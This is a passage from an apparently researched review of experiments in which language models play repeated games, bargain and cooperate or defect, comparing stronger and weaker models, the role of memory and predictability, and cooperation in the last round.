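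A more capable model can also do worse. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested six older models against a bot that repeats its move after a loss and, after a win, switches to the move its last one would have beaten. A player who has just beaten this bot can win again by repeating the same move. People won an average of 6.4 more rounds than they lost, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, lost 20 more than it won. The averages for single models apparently come from only three matches each, but a result this lopsided is unlikely to be bad luck.

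Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found something similar in hide-and-seek, a version of matching pennies in which the seeker tries to match the hider's choice. One of their programs, whose internal state consists of 37 numbers, models how its opponent learns. Over 50 rounds, the 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 lost an average of 4.9 points to this program as seeker and 11.1 as hider. The 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0 as seeker and 16.1 as hider.

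### Zero-sum games between models

Experiments against a bot with a fixed rule can't show what happens when both sides adapt. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) had five language models play each other in a game based on an ancient Chinese story about a horse race. Each player has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both players secretly pick a horse they haven't used yet, and whoever picked the faster one wins a point.

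A player who always runs its horses from fastest to slowest is easy to beat. The opponent runs its slowest horse in the first round, then its fastest against the second fastest, its second fastest against the third fastest, and so on, losing one round and winning six. A player who picks at random among its remaining horses breaks even on average whatever the opponent does, so it can't be exploited this way.

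Language models are poor at choosing randomly, so Yang supplied random choices. Before each round, the computer drew one of the model's remaining horses at random and suggested it. The model could ignore the suggestions, but it could also randomize perfectly by always following them.

The two weaker models, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the suggestions, even when the prompt told them that choosing at random was the equilibrium strategy. Doubao kept running its fastest horse early throughout the repeated races. The three stronger models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) followed the suggestions more often when the prompt included this hint. They stopped choosing at random against weaker opponents and exploited the patterns they saw, but moved towards randomizing against each other. The stronger models won more races overall.

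This pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is thin. Each pair of models played only ten races under each of three prompts. Yang's measure also shows only whether a model followed the suggestion, so a model that ignored it and mixed up its horses in some other way would look as deterministic as one that always ran them in the same order.

Xie and colleagues ran a test closer to the theorems, in which two unequal models played 50 rounds of matching pennies. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on good replies to several programs. Before training, it lost about 14 points per match to the program with 37 numbers, and afterwards it roughly broke even. When the trained model then played OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4, it gained 1.9 points per match as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider.

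A loss of 14.7 points in 50 rounds means that GPT-5.4 guessed right about 65 percent of the time. That doesn't necessarily take much memory. If the small model had hidden in the same place in 65 percent of the rounds, a one-state machine that always looked there would have done equally well. Training had taught the small model to cope with particular opponents without making it unpredictable.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament that included the newest models. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 computer-generated card games, all zero-sum, with betting and hidden cards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came last, with a winning margin about 3.3 chips per game lower. But each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about who they were playing, so a stronger model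 had almost no chance to learn its opponent's habits.

To find out where the weaker models lost their chips, Shadarevian and colleagues calculated equilibrium strategies for 27 of the games. An equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit a particular opponent, so a player who loses to it over both seats must be making bad moves. Five leading models broke even against these strategies. The three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal, and their most common mistake was misjudging the strength of their own cards.

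The models rarely randomized where an equilibrium strategy would, and the strongest almost always made the same choice in the same situation. This loses nothing against an equilibrium strategy, because all the actions that the equilibrium randomizes between earn the same amount. An opponent who knew about these fixed choices could have gained about 0.06 chips per deal from the best models and 0.13 from the weakest, assuming play otherwise followed the equilibrium. Failing to randomize therefore explains little of the gap in this tournament. It would matter more over many rounds, when an opponent has time to discover the pattern.

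### Bargaining over a price

When two people trade, both can gain, but every extra dollar in the price moves from the buyer to the seller. *Project Deal* (2026) describes the results of a marketplace that Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, set up in December 2025, where Claude models acted as trading agents for 69 of its employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The agents then posted offers and haggled without further human involvement.

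Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods afterwards.

The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The last column gives the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the choice of model made no difference.

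| Outcome | Difference with Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The mean price was about $20, so Opus was worth roughly 13 percent of that to a seller and 12 percent to a buyer. In one case an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent got $38 for the same bike from the same buyer. People didn't notice the difference, rating deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

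Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed runs, which makes this stronger evidence than a simple comparison of users. The price estimates are less reliable because they cover only items that sold, and Opus agents may have been better at finding promising trades.

The advantage in this market seems to have come from opening prices and concessions, and nothing in the market resembles the theorems' long series of hidden moves. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices.

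In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) found larger gaps in simpler bargaining games. In one, a player proposes how to split 100 units and the two can negotiate over several turns, but both get nothing if they fail to agree. When Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed and GPT-4.1 mini responded, Gemini kept an average of 83.35 units. In a second game, a seller who values an item at 40 bargains with a buyer who values it at 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to get more than its opponent in either role, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both.

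When Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet bargained against copies of themselves, the sellers often opened at 50 or another multiple of five, whatever the item had cost them. Ríos and colleagues suggest that opponents might exploit this predictability. But a seller who opens at 50 regardless of its costs also reveals nothing about them, so being predictable isn't necessarily a weakness in bargaining the way it is in matching pennies.

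Project Deal compared two models from the same company, and its result may not carry over to models from different ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. Among models from the same company, the more capable one usually got the better deal. For example, against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 percent of the joint gain, while a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2 percent.

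Across companies, a model's maker was a better predictor of its results than its ability was. When models from the same company bargained with each other, the buyer got an average of 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. As a seller, Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27 percent against the top models of the other two companies. This resembles Gilboa and Samet's finding that a less capable player can do well by being rigid when both sides can gain, although Liang and Xu didn't test whether rigidity was the cause.

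Ability mattered more for avoiding bad deals. In 19.2 percent of negotiations between the least capable models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money. This happened in 0.6 percent of negotiations with mid-range models and never with the most capable ones. As in the card games, weaker models do worse partly because they make mistakes even against opponents that aren't clever.

### Believing what other players announce

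In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of five agents that announced their moves before making them, but weren't bound by the announcements. The agents used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and played each of six games for ten rounds.

The largest gaps appeared in the diner's dilemma, a prisoner's dilemma for groups. Five diners split a bill equally, and each can order a cheap or an expensive meal. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others do, but everyone gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap meal and only 2 if all order the expensive one. The table shows the average payoffs when one Llama agent, which announced first, played with four agents of another kind.

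| The other four agents | Llama's payoff | Payoff of each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |

Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the other agents announced that they would do so, and the others then ordered the expensive one. It did even worse when it announced last, because it had received more of these misleading announcements. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents, every agent ordered the expensive meal every time, and each scored 2.

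The gap appeared in the first round, before anyone had a history to learn from, and lasted for all ten, so longer memory can't have caused it. Llama also didn't need to hide its moves, since always ordering the expensive meal would have guaranteed it a payoff of at least 2. It lost because it kept acting on announcements that the others didn't honour.

Llama also isn't clearly the weaker player in every sense. An all-Llama group of five agents averaged 2.99, while an all-GPT group of five averaged 2.00. The gaps also depended on the game. They reached 0.45 in a game about contributing to a shared pool, and were smaller still in games where believing an announcement doesn't directly benefit the others.

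### Longer memory or predictable play?

In repeated zero-sum games, a stronger model could win because it keeps track of more history or because its opponent fails to randomize. Both matter to some degree, since the opponent's play must contain a pattern and the stronger model must remember enough of the game to detect it. If memory is the deciding factor, the weaker model needs a better record of the game to avoid exploitation, but if predictability is, it needs only a reliable source of randomness.

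The best evidence for memory comes from the forecasting tables that Wang and colleagues fitted to their players. But even the largest table has only 27 entries, and GPT OSS 120B received the same full record of the game as the stronger models. Its win rate against the fixed-rule bots fell as the record grew longer. Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't use so much information well.

Cross and colleagues varied how a model uses the record of past rounds. They built an agent from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and had it play the seven fixed-rule bots. Given that record and told to reason step by step, the agent won only 14 to 50 percent of rounds against the four simplest bots. They then had it propose rules that the bot might be following, score each rule by how well it predicted the next moves, and keep the best. Its win rate rose to between 74 and 77 percent against the simplest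 bots, except the one that copies its opponent, whose rule it kept getting wrong. When they told the agent the bot's rule, it won more than 80 percent of rounds against six of the seven. The agent had enough history but lacked the right idea about what to look for, and asking it for more guesses of the same kind didn't solve the problem.

Newer models have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 records of past play in hide-and-seek and asked it to choose the next action. It picked the best action in 66.7 percent of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and in 96.3 percent when they gave it the correct estimate.

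Shadarevian and colleagues ran a similar comparison with card-playing programs, whose strategies they either showed to the models or kept hidden. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible reply) to 1 (the best), the models scored as follows in five games.

| Model | Program hidden | Program shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

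Scores slightly above 1 are due to chance in the deals. The two stronger models could exploit an opponent almost perfectly once they knew how it played. Llama did no better with complete knowledge of its opponent, so more memory of past deals would hardly have helped it. The theorems assume that a player can find the best reply to a known machine, but in these experiments only the stronger models came close to doing so.

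There is also direct evidence that models can play predictably. When Zheng and colleagues had their six models play 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each other, a model's next move detectably depended on the previous round's result in 63 of 126 cases. The same was true of people in 36 of 90 cases. An opponent can exploit this pattern by remembering only the previous round.

The most direct test of the memory explanation would be to shorten the stronger model's record and see whether its advantage disappears, but no experiment here does this. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) instead tests whether a model that can't see past moves can defend itself, using a prompting method that makes its choices follow the intended probabilities more closely. The model played 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten strong bots from a public collection. The bots could see every earlier move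 by both players, and the model could see none. With the new prompt, the model was able to defend itself.

On this evidence, predictability matters more than memory in repeated zero-sum games. A model with no record of the game did about as well as opponents that had a complete record.

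## Memory, foresight and cooperation among AI agents

In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, finite automata can cooperate if they have too few free states to count to the last round. A language model doesn't have to count if its prompt includes the length of the game and the current round. If it still cooperates in the last round, its cooperation must have some other cause.

### Ten rounds, announced in advance

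Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. The games included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, one with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and several games about contributing to or using up a shared resource. Before each move, the prompt gave the full record of play so far, the current round number and the total number of rounds, usually ten. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the models cooperated in the ten-round games.

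| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 69.0 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 68.9 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
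| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 18.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

In round 10, the last round, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped cooperating entirely, and GPT-4.1 almost entirely. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting is the best reply to tit-for-tat or the grim trigger. In the standard game it scores 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout.

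GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, which fits the result of backward induction when both players are known to be rational. Against tit-for-tat, however, always defecting earns only 14 points. Always defecting also doesn't require foresight, since defection is the better choice in a single round too. In the example Affonso gives, the model's output simply describes defection as the dominant strategy.

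None of these results shows cooperation unravelling from the last round backwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated as often in round 9 as in round 8. But the more expensive models (including all those in the table except Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 Nano) played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. A player has no reason to defect in round 9 against an opponent that never defects first. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if two of these models played each other and each expected the other to defect at the end.

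The choice of opponents also affects the figures for the Claude models. Some of the fixed strategies always defect or choose at random, which helps explain the drop in cooperation after round 1. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection. Many of its defections in round 10 were probably retaliation rather than attempts to exploit the last round, especially since it defected slightly more often in round 9 than in round 10. According to Affonso, Anthropic's leading models cooperated 100 percent of the time in the standard game against an opponent that always cooperates, so they passed up the 2 extra points they could have earned by defecting in the last round.

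Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as a goal in itself, since their written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. The data are also consistent with models that don't apply backward induction. Neither explanation involves an inability to count rounds, because the prompt included the count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9, so at least one model in the family did react to the end of the game.

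Most of these models also follow rules that a very small machine could carry out. Claude Opus 4.6 plays much like tit-for-tat. Affonso compares the Gemini 3 models to the grim trigger because they almost never cooperated right after a defection, but tit-for-tat also defects right after a defection.

Over all rounds, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of this gap may come from the opponents, because the 16 mostly cheaper models also played each other, and some of them defected almost all the time. But cooperation also varied widely within that group. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer's newer models can be much more or much less cooperative than its older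 ones, and their general ability doesn't predict the direction of the change.

### Models that ignore the last round

Some smaller models don't seem to react to the end of a game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four agents play a ten-round public goods game. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four agents, so contributing a token cost its owner 0.6 tokens but made the group 0.6 tokens richer. As in the prisoner's dilemma, backward induction implies that agents should contribute nothing in any round.

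People who played this game contributed about 0.91 tokens less each round, whereas the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. In the last round, the 32-billion-parameter model still contributed an average of 8.0 tokens, at a net loss of about 4.8, and the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 15.6, at a net loss of about 9.3.

The prompt gave the length of the game but didn't number the current round, so a model had to infer from the list of past rounds that it had reached the tenth. Teo therefore also tried a prompt that announced the final round. With that prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the settings for how randomly it chose words, and Teo treats the exception as noise. However, the sample prompt in the paper announces the final round of a ten-round game after listing only two rounds. If the models received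 it in that form, the prompt contradicted itself about when the game would end.

The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave an 80 percent chance of another round after each one than when the game had a fixed length. Smaller models contributed about the same in both cases. Teo concludes that the largest model associates open-ended games with cooperation but doesn't work out what follows from being in the last round. Lack of memory doesn't explain this failure of reasoning, because the model had the whole record in its prompt.

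Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than these. The Gemini results fit this suggestion, but the Claude results show that more capable models don't necessarily defect at the end.

### A last round the players didn't know about

Whether cooperation in the last round is surprising depends on what the players know, and experimenters can get this wrong. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found such a mistake in the first version of their study, in which seven language models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could make promises to each other.

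The first version described games of random length with a known maximum of 15 rounds. A known maximum is enough for backward induction, because players who reached round 15 would know it was the last. Under backward induction, any cooperation departed from equilibrium.

The models were not in fact told that every game would last exactly 15 rounds, though the prompt showed the number of the current round. They cooperated about 89 to 95 percent of the time, right through to round 15. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now describe this as behaviour in a game of unknown length, where cooperation can be an equilibrium. With their payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that defects against the grim trigger gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if there is always at least a 50 percent chance of another round.

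If the number of rounds had not been announced, Gemini 3 Pro might have looked like a steady cooperator in Affonso's experiment too. Cooperation up to the last round is evidence about foresight only if the players knew which round was last.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a second problem that could distort measurements of strategy. They had capped the length of the models' answers, and some models reached the cap and returned an empty answer. The software then recorded a fixed move, so a model that had failed to answer could look like one that stuck to a single action.

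### When a longer record reduces cooperation

In games with no fixed end, giving a model a longer record of past rounds can make it less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from 0 to 80. They told the models that there was a 99 percent chance of another round after each one, and instructed them to maximize their total long-run payoff.

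The researchers tested seven models in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims differ, the player with the lower claim gets that amount plus 2 points, and the other player gets the lower claim minus 2. The table shows the percentage of the time that two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, cooperated in three settings.

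| Past rounds shown | 20B, prisoner's dilemma | 120B, public goods | 120B, trust game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 99.1 | 72.5 | 82.8 |
| 2 | 92.1 | 75.4 | 92.7 |
| 5 | 36.2 | 50.4 | 98.7 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| 40 | 12.3 | 7.3 | 14.4 |
| 80 | 20.6 | 4.0 | 7.3 |

A model whose prompt includes no past rounds can't reward cooperation or punish defection, so it has little reason to cooperate. Including one or two rounds usually raised cooperation sharply. Cooperation fell with longer records in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, it stayed above 90 percent whenever the prompt showed at least two rounds.

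The prisoner's dilemma was the least affected game. Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round when they could see at least one earlier round. The exceptions were GPT-OSS 20B and Mistral 7B, which fell from 96.9 percent with two visible rounds to 85.3 percent with 80. In the trust game, six of the seven models cooperated less when they saw a longer record. Some of the 18 declines were small, such as Mistral's in the trust game, from 37.8 to 34.8 percent.

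Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to how long a defection stays visible. If the prompt shows the last two rounds, a defection drops out after two more rounds. If it shows 80, one defection and the retaliation that follows can influence the next 80 decisions. When the prompt showed two rounds of the trust game, the reasoning given by Google's Gemma 3 12B was that switching to cooperation might break a run of defections. With 80 rounds visible, its reasoning was that the other player kept defecting and that there was no reason to change strategy.

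### Pairs and groups with unequal memory

Liu and colleagues also paired two copies of the same model, one that saw two past rounds and one that saw 80. In the trust game, the copy that saw 80 rounds cooperated less in all five models tested. The gap was largest for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, where the copy that saw two rounds cooperated 32.3 percent of the time and the copy that saw 80 cooperated 4.2 percent of the time.

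The two roles in the trust game have different payoffs, and the agent with the long record always played the second role. Players are easier to compare in the public goods game because all three face the same choice. Each starts a round with 1 point and either keeps it or contributes it. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides the result equally among all three.

In groups of three GPT-OSS 20B agents, one with the short record contributed 37.7 percent of the time, while two with the long record contributed 5.0 percent of the time. From these rates, one can work out the average payoffs per round:

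| Group | Agents that see 2 rounds | Agents that see 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Three with the short record | 1.24 | – |
| One with the short record, two with the long | 0.86 | 1.19 |

The agents with the long record did better than their partner, but slightly worse than they would have in a group where everyone had the short record. Their partner would have got at least 1 point per round by never contributing.

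This pattern doesn't hold for every model. Groups of three Llama 4 Scout agents contributed 82.6 percent of the time when all three had the short record, 88.7 percent when one had the long record, and 90.1 percent when two did. When all three had the long record, the rate was 45.8 percent and varied widely between runs.

### Testing the cause

A long prompt might reduce cooperation simply because models handle long texts less well. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the trust game prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table gives the cooperation rates in percent.

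| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |

All five models cooperated more with a long record of cooperation than with only two real rounds, so the length of the prompt was not the main problem. A long memory can also support cooperation if the history it contains is cooperative.

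In a second test, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on about 1,750 examples of reasoning focused on future benefits, taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50.3 to 99.9 percent in that game and from 34.8 to 100 percent in the trust game, which wasn't part of the training. The researchers chose the examples for their reasoning, not for the action that followed, but 98 percent of them ended in cooperation, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate.

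The traveler's dilemma provides the best evidence against the simplest version of this objection. The training examples labeled the cooperative action A0, but in the traveler's dilemma A0 is the least cooperative claim. A model that had only learned to pick A0 would have done badly there, yet cooperation rose from 16.6 to 95.9 percent. The trained model might still have learned a general habit of cooperating. Since it played copies of itself, the experiment doesn't show whether it would still punish an opponent that kept defecting.

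The models also played without writing out any reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B then cooperated 100 percent of the time in the trust game, compared with 6.9 percent when it reasoned first. This is the largest such difference in the study, and in some settings the effect was reversed. Gemma, for example, cooperated 53 percent of the time in the public goods game with reasoning and never without it. Even without reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 96.8 to 25.3 percent when it saw a longer record. Written reasoning can therefore make this decline worse, but it isn't the only cause.

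### Why this doesn't test Neyman's theorem

Liu and colleagues' finding that agents cooperate more when they remember less doesn't confirm Neyman's theorem. The theorem concerns games of known length, and the players in their experiment didn't know which round would be the last. They also received the current round number however little history they saw, so shortening the history didn't affect their ability to count rounds.

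Even players with unlimited memory have good reason to cooperate in this experiment. In its prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 200 points for mutual cooperation, 100 for mutual defection, and 300 for defecting against a cooperator. With a 99 percent chance of another round, the game lasts 99 more rounds on average, so defecting against the grim trigger gains 100 points now and loses about 9,900 later. Cooperation broke down because of how the models responded to the record, not because a longer memory gave them a new reason to defect.

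To test the theorem's mechanism properly, an experimenter would tell the agents the length of the game but not the number of the current round, and show them only the last few rounds. The experimenter could then add the round number and see whether cooperation fell. None of these experiments made that comparison.

### What reasoning agents converge to

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that AI agents with certain abilities eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in endlessly repeated games, without any special training for the game. The result also holds for agents whose strategies have bounded memory.

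In the proof, each agent starts with beliefs about which strategies the others might be using and updates those beliefs as it observes their moves. It then samples one set of strategies according to the probabilities it assigns them and plays a best reply to that set. Kang argues that this describes language models better than the usual assumption that players always choose the action with the highest expected payoff. As the agents' predictions improve, their replies become nearly optimal against what the others actually do.

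The result requires that the agents' initial beliefs not rule out how the others actually play. It also excludes games where every player needs to hide its next action, such as rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, so it doesn't apply to the main example of a larger machine exploiting a smaller one.

Kang distinguishes between agents that plan ahead and agents that only predict the next move and choose the best reply to it. The second kind still settle into an approximate equilibrium of the stage game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. To sustain cooperation, an agent has to consider how its current move will affect later rounds. Kang reports that simulations of five repeated games with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small reasoning model, matched these predictions.

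Planning ahead makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. If two agents have defected for 80 rounds and each correctly expects the other to keep defecting no matter what, neither can gain by cooperating, and better predictions wouldn't change that.
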